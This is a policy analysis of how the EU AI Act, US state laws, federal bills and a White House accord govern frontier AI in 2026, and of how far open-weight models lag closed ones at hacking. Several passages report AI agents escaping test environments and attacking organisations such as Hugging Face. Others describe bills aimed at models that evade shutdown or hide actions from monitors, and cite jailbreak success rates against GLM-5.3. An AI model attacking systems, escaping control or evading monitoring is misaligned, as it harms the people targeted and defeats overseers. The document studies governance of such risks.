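Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets its legal duties under the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

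A signatory with a systemic-risk model files a Safety and Security Model Report with the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report describes the tests, their results and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summary. The company has to publish one only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

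The AI Office gets the full report, except for anything that national security law forbids the company to share. If the NSA gave an American developer a classified score for its model, the developer might have to leave the score out of the European report. The Commission could then be judging the model without evidence that another government considers decisive.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials and the experts they appoint to keep companies' trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for data they strictly need, store it securely, and delete it when they no longer need it. Because these duties bind the officials, the developer remains free to publish its own report, unlike a company that holds classified information. If it doesn't publish one, outsiders can at least ask it why.

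Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A description of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them, and a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard would help people misuse the model. But the same protection covers a company's argument that its model is safe enough to sell, even if that argument is bad. Anyone living in the Union can ask the Commission for a document, but the Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The person who asked can challenge a refusal in court.

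The Commission has also withheld facts that would not help an attacker. In September it would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in Europe, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It also declined at first to name the companies it had questioned.

### The route to the courts

A developer can challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can annul a decision that lacks proper reasons or misapplies the Act. They have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. Developers have no comparable route under Executive Order 14409 or the American export statute.

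Challenging the Commission's decision in court does not suspend it. A developer that had to withdraw a model would need to ask for a temporary order or lose customers while it waited for the judgment. Users would find it even harder to bring a challenge. A hospital that lost a model because of a decision addressed to the developer would generally have to show that the decision affected it directly and individually, a test that EU courts interpret strictly. Nobody has yet applied these rules in a case about a general-purpose model.

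### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The first serious cases arose before the Commission had its powers. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to officials on 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about their models' attacks on other organisations before the news became public. This is a modest success for the duty to report incidents, although the companies might have told the Commission anyway.

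The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

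On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters it was high time for developers "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to the news agency report *KI-Angriffe*.

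The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

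In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had asked many questions but had not imposed a fine or announced a restriction on a model.

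A formal case would face at least two legal problems, the first of which is an exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. At least one of the models in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as use, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission might treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it. If it fails for unreleased models, the Act will not cover a period in which developers may be running their most capable systems with the fewest safeguards.

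The second problem is that the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine only in August 2026, after the attacks. The companies will probably argue that it can't punish them for what happened before then. The Commission could avoid that dispute by focusing on what they have done since.

### How the EU got access to Claude Mythos

The Act did little to help the EU get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, after Commission officials lobbied for it. Reports in June that the agency already had the model were premature. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* quotes ENISA as saying that the conditions were still under discussion. One open question was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while officials used the model on them.

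According to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, the American government also had to approve access, and sources said it had at first opposed giving the model to foreign governments because it wanted to keep America's lead. The export order of 12 June then complicated the talks further.

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then, ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

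Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission had by then held its power to evaluate models for five weeks, but that power is for checking whether a developer is complying. It does not entitle a cybersecurity agency to use a model to search for flaws in European networks, or give European hospitals a head start. Although the Union can fine a company that sells a dangerous model in Europe, it has no obvious way to make a company supply one. The evaluation power might not apply to a model that a developer kept out of Europe.

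Earlier access would have helped only to a limited extent. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). A provider that slow would have spent the whole three-month delay applying a single patch that already existed.

### Compute, speed and verification

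Critics of the Act usually start with its compute threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses the threshold using the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. With some further training, the company turned V3 into R1. The presumption would have missed R1, although it was one of the most capable models of early 2025 and rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

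The threshold also catches models that are no longer advanced. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that it was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then made. If training compute has kept growing fourfold a year, frontier models now use about 16 times as much as in 2024, yet the threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in July 2026. A developer of an unremarkable model may therefore have to write safety reports from which officials learn little.

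The Act addresses each problem. The Commission can designate a model like R1 individually, and it can exempt a model if the developer makes a good case that it is harmless. It must also update the thresholds as technology changes, by a "delegated act", secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. These powers make the compute line a reasonable first filter. But the Commission can designate a model only after someone has noticed it, and by then an open-weight model may have spread around the world.

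The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later, whereas Trump gave his agencies 60 days. The Union has since acted more quickly, passing the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) less than eight months after the Commission proposed them. But one of their main effects was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

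The Act provides much more accountability than the American arrangements of 2026. Developers know the threshold, can contest their classification, and can challenge decisions in court. It is too early to say whether the Act makes anyone safer. The duties already applied when the attacks of 2026 happened, and because the reports are unpublished, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the companies would have been more careless without the duties.

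The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. A company calculates its own compute, runs most of its own tests and reports the results. In an open letter in November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check these claims, Uuk reports. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts and a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In September it was still building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself.

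## Published rules in the United States: state laws, the White House Accord and bills in Congress

The United States also has published rules for frontier developers, but the binding ones are state laws. The President and six companies have a voluntary accord, and several bills are before Congress.

### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, restrictions and the results of their risk assessments.

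A company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Developers send some information only to officials. They report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Large developers also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

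Californians therefore get more information than Europeans, who may see only a summary of a developer's safety report. But California's penalties are much smaller. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million under the AI Act.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which requires safety audits from 2028, had passed by the time Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In October 2026 California adopted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Validation is useful because a developer that chooses and pays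 its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend a model or decide who may use it. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but a developer with a weak framework can describe it honestly, follow it and release the model. Crowell & Moring lists the duties across the states as transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, none of which lets officials take a model off the market.

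### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override these state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The White House (2026) has also proposed a national policy framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July.

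The most detailed plan is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already met strong opposition over pre-emption. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would spare laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws that apply to everyone, and ordinary claims for damages.

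SB 53 straddles that line. Its framework covers risks that arise during development, while its reports on new models are due at release, so courts might have to separate the two. A large developer would notice little difference at first, because the draft has the same $500 million revenue threshold and incident-report deadlines as SB 53. California would lose more, because it could not tighten its rules on development if the federal ones proved too weak.

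The sponsors released the draft for comment and then introduced a bill developed from it, as Rep. Obernolte's office announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as before two House committees. In late October, Crowell & Moring wrote that Congress was still considering it.

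### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into systems
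2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord sets no threshold at which a model is too dangerous to release, and it has no penalty. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four steps commits a company to publishing the auditors' findings. SB 53 is stricter because a developer must publish its framework and can be fined for breaking it.

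Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. The dates are public, so outsiders can at least check whether a company made its announcement on time.

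The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could cause trouble under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A statute would avoid much of this problem because each company could comply without making an agreement with its rivals. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

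### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office.

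The Force has 120 days to report to the President. MeriTalk (2026) mentions that period together with the 4 October announcement, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the Force's first meeting on 15 October, when it adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February. At that meeting, the members asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

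Clayton's priority is a system for reporting incidents, and he has said the Force is considering making reports mandatory. His example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents submitted to the State Department's website during testing between May and August. The Force's leaders had just warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate repairs. The warning, as Stan quotes it, contains no deadline, so a developer's lawyers would have to guess when a report to Washington becomes late. Developers in California have 15 days to tell the state.

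### Disclosure and access in the federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set such a deadline, at 72 hours. It borrows heavily from SB 53, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. Developers have more duties as they grow:

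| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Public report with each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

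The spending test makes such a low revenue test for large developers possible. A start-up can spend billions of its investors' money and build a frontier model long before its annual revenue reaches SB 53's $500 million threshold.

The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare companies whose models are no longer advanced. But if better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute, officials could not extend the law to cover it, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model individually. The department would have to propose its rules and take public comments, a step it skipped for the AI Diffusion Rule.

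Under the bill, companies could remove sensitive material from their reports but would have to justify each removal and send the full version to a new Under Secretary for AI Security. If the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a company had removed too much from a verifier's report, the Under Secretary would have to review the removals within 30 days. A journalist or a hospital could not ask for that review, and the bill exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

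The bill also lets a developer delay the public report if it gives customers early access to a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary at once, and must publish it when it releases the model without those terms. A programme like Project Glasswing could probably qualify. But the bill sets no maximum delay, so a developer might keep a model in confidential use for years.

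The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to publish the thresholds, based on capability or other criteria, that determine which models are covered, but almost everything developers submitted would stay private. Developers would have seven days to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, thefts of weights, and dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons or AI research. They would also report near misses, in which only luck prevented serious harm. The department would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, including both minority leaders, within 48 hours if the danger was immediate and within 30 days otherwise. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows the bill in committee since 25 June.

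The bill would encourage honest reports by barring governments from using them to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. But officials could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security. The Commerce Secretary, who would receive the reports, also sent the letter that cut off Fable 5 on national security grounds, so a developer could reasonably worry that an honest report would lead to another such letter.

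The Great American AI Act draft would also require large developers to let eligible maintainers of critical open-source software use their models for security work, so companies would no longer have full control over who gets access. It would authorise CISA to pay maintainers for patching and security audits, which is probably the more valuable half of the proposal, since many volunteers already have more reports than they can handle.

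### Emergency powers

The state laws provide transparency without an emergency power over models, while in June the federal government used export law as an emergency power without published criteria. Two of the bills would create a power to restrict models and set conditions for using it:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director |
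| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| Possible restrictions | Suspending or limiting development, release or internal use | Any proportionate action, including shutdown |
| Time limit | Provisional and final orders both lapse | None |
| Disclosure | Written reasons in a final order, and criteria for lifting it | Report to Congress, and notice to users where practicable |
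| Challenge | Orders can be set aside, limited or suspended | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |

The sponsors' summary of the Great American AI Act draft lists no power to restrict a model, although attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations. The AI Incident Reporting Act does not expressly grant such a power either.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an order before anyone was hurt and could limit it to particular users, purposes or means of access, so the government could create an access tier by law. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's order would have to describe the dangerous conduct and, if the developer could remove the danger, explain what it needed to fix. These details would have answered much of what the four members of Congress were still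 asking Secretary Lutnick six days after he restricted Fable 5.

Some of these safeguards are weaker than they appear. A provisional order needs only a preliminary basis. The Secretary would have to support a finding with a technical assessment only if the department had already published relevant methods, so a department that had published none would not need an assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule that official.

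It is doubtful whether Fable 5 would have met the bill's test. For a cyber weapon, the model must provide help that is "not publicly available", and Anthropic reported that other public models could find the same flaws. But a separate clause excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so the government could argue that the other models' abilities did not exempt Fable. Officials would also have needed evidence of damage on the scale of $1 billion or 50 casualties, and they have never published any.

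The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not have applied to Fable in June, because researchers had found a weakness but no incident covered by the bill had occurred. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote it mainly for models that escape human control. A model's unintended conduct counts as an incident if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Interfering with a shutdown or hiding an action from a monitoring system also counts, even if nobody is harmed.

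The bill doesn't count incidents that occur during structured testing. This exception is sensible for a laboratory exercise that provokes bad behaviour on purpose, but OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI could argue that the exception applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment.

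The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour, that sum buys 50 million hours, or at the chip's rated speed

5 × 10⁷ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the price of compute halved, however, a developer could use twice as much without being covered. Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year and could correct for this then.

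A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, during which the model would stay restricted, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Since the order would have no time limit, a company that lost there might have to wait until officials changed their minds. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

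The bill takes some account of customers. When writing its rules on shutdowns, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving services to a backup or an older model. A hospital with a planned switch like this would be much better off than Fable's customers were on 12 June.

The Center for American Progress calls both bills early attempts at the kind of law it wants, which would let the government temporarily restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote by Congress to overturn a restriction. It wants these limits to apply whichever law officials use. Otherwise, the Commerce Secretary could avoid them by sending another export letter.

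Limits on emergency orders would also not prevent an administration from abusing its choice of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody would have suspended a model, so no official would have to give reasons.

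## How long restricted access keeps a capability from rivals

The bills in Congress would let officials suspend an American model, but they could not stop a foreign developer from building one with the same abilities. A restriction therefore only delays rivals, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the nearest unrestricted model is. Researchers usually measure this lag using open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from those models.

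### Lags measured up to July 2026

Testers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

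The May figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The open-weight models were 8 points behind. Epoch AI also found that the best closed models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that speed the gap would be

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The two figures may differ because developers release models at irregular intervals and testers must decide how close a score counts as a match. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according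 to CAISI evaluation*. A four-month lag is probably near the short end for general ability.

The most detailed measurements for hacking are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave two Chinese models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. It also ran them ten times on its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

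| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, since its model did worse on the network than a closed model seven months older. AISI trusts the network results less because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long job. The networks have no active defenders. AISI may have slightly underestimated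 the open-weight models because it didn't tune them.

Other testers got similar results. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, found open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus measured tasks by how long they take a human, and found that the length of task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open model could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

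### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI warned that it could not tell from its figures whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Two Chinese releases in the summer provided some evidence.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the model as the end of that lead. The headline was premature for hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks on ExploitBench, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average.

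The assessment gives no lag in months, and any figure would depend on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole network attack. About three months after Anthropic announced that model, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best closed models complete it six or seven times in ten. That difference may not matter much to a criminal who can try many weakly defended companies, but it would matter to a spy who has to avoid notice.

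Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On that measure, Anthropic's partners had a head start of less than five months.

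Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a dangerous open-weight rival supports its argument for safeguards. Its researchers also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. But Fasano and colleagues could cite CAISI, which published its own assessment on 17 September and ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable at hacking. (CAISI's home page still omitted this assessment in late November.)

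Epoch AI measured a longer lag on its cyber index, where GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. Counted back from August, that lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier in January or February, before Mythos Preview was publicly known. GLM-5.3 may be closer to the frontier in writing exploits than in other hacking skills.

Memorized code may also inflate some scores. Irregular, a company that tests models, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also use remembered code. A model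 that relies on it would presumably do worse on a hospital's private software than on a famous browser.

### What shortens the lag

Rivals can catch up by doing their own research. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release did not give every criminal this ability, but it shows how briefly Anthropic was the only developer with it. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only two months, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that both use the same base model of 700 billion parameters. The improvement therefore came after the main training run, where a compute threshold is least likely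 to catch it.

A rival can skip some of that research through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. Trump administration officials complained about Chinese companies doing this in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Restricting access to the stronger model helps because a rival can't train on answers it never sees. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This is a guess, but it would make sense if the American models' safeguards kept exploits out of their answers.

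A rival that stole the model's weights would have the capability immediately. A rival that borrowed or stole an approved user's account would get less, because the developer can notice the misuse and close the account. The reported concern about a South Korean partner in Project Glasswing was about this kind of account access, but officials have not published evidence of misuse.

The measured lags don't cover stolen or secret models, because testers can examine only models that developers release or share. A state that had stolen an American model or built its own for espionage would have little reason to do either. The lag of four to seven months is therefore an estimate of when ordinary criminals may get an ability, and the most capable governments could have it much sooner.

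### What defenders can fix in that time

Suppose defenders have a list of known flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every three months. After t months they have fixed a share of

1 − 2^(−t/3),

which is 60% after four months and 80% after seven. The extra three months halve the number of open flaws, so it matters where in AISI's range the true lag falls.

Three months is only an assumption, but Anthropic's counts for open-source software allow a rough check. On 22 May, 1,499 reported flaws had no known fix. By 2 November, 5.4 months later, maintainers had fixed 532 more. If all 532 were among those 1,499, maintainers fixed 35% of the group in that time and would fix half in about 8.5 months. But many of the fixes were probably for flaws reported later. If reports arrived steadily, about 3,000 flaws were open at any time and maintainers fixed 3.3% of them a month. At that rate, fixing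 half would take about 21 months.

| Time to fix half | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (assumed) | 60% | 80% |
| 8.5 months (most favourable reading of the counts) | 28% | 43% |
| 21 months (steady reports) | 12% | 21% |

Anthropic's counts miss some unannounced fixes, so the true fix rates are probably somewhat higher. Organisations with paid security staff can also fix bugs much faster than volunteers. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

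The calculation leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding and the fact that defenders can't fix flaws nobody has reported. It also counts all flaws equally, although an attacker may need only one, and fixing 80% of 10,000 serious flaws still leaves 2,000. Finally, it gives every defender the full head start, but the organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had less than three months before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights.

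A fix also takes time to reach users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of attacks on flaws already fixed in the source code, found a median of 19 days between a fix and the Firefox release that contained it. Businesses typically take many weeks or months to repair vulnerable software. During that time, a fix in public source code can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster can therefore increase the danger to people who update slowly.

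### Arguments over exempting open-weight models

The American review framework reportedly exempts the open-weight models that end these head starts. Supporters of the exemption argue that the government can't recall a model once people have copied it. They add that the framework depends on developers wanting good relations with Washington, and that Chinese companies have little reason to care about that. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios, referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

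The other argument for an exemption is that it helps competition by sparing developers who are trying to catch up with the largest companies a review they can hardly afford. AISI also lists advantages of open-weight models for users. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and no developer or government can take it away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

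Critics reply that the exemption covers the models US officials fear most. Nolan names the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese companies a "boost".

The supporters are right that this framework can't control Chinese developers. But released weights can't be recalled, which is a reason to review American open-weight models before release. Z.ai showed that a short delay is practical. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. However, even if defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every three months, they would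 fix only about 10% in two weeks.

The government has also considered putting the developers of Chinese models on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches. The proposed No Adversarial AI Act would bar the models from federal agencies, according to R&D World. These measures might protect government data or American developers' sales, but they would do little against a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

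### Defenders and allies without access

A restriction also keeps the model from defenders outside the tier, while attackers can use any open model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued in June that the United States was denying defenders its best model just as attackers were getting capable open ones. The comparison was a little unfair at the time, because anyone, including defenders, could buy closed models about as good as GLM-5.2 and use them except where the safeguards refused legitimate work.

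His argument became stronger when GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Keeping Mythos Preview from a hospital's security team no longer protected anyone from an attacker who could download an equivalent model. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights would have loosened as open models improved. Anthropic and OpenAI could tie their access tiers to open models in a similar way, but they would have to measure hacking ability instead of compute.

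Allies have waited longest for access. ENISA received Mythos 5 only after Z.ai's planned release date for GLM-5.3's weights, so it missed the whole period in which Mythos Preview had no open equivalent. The access was still worth having because Mythos 5 is stronger than Mythos Preview.

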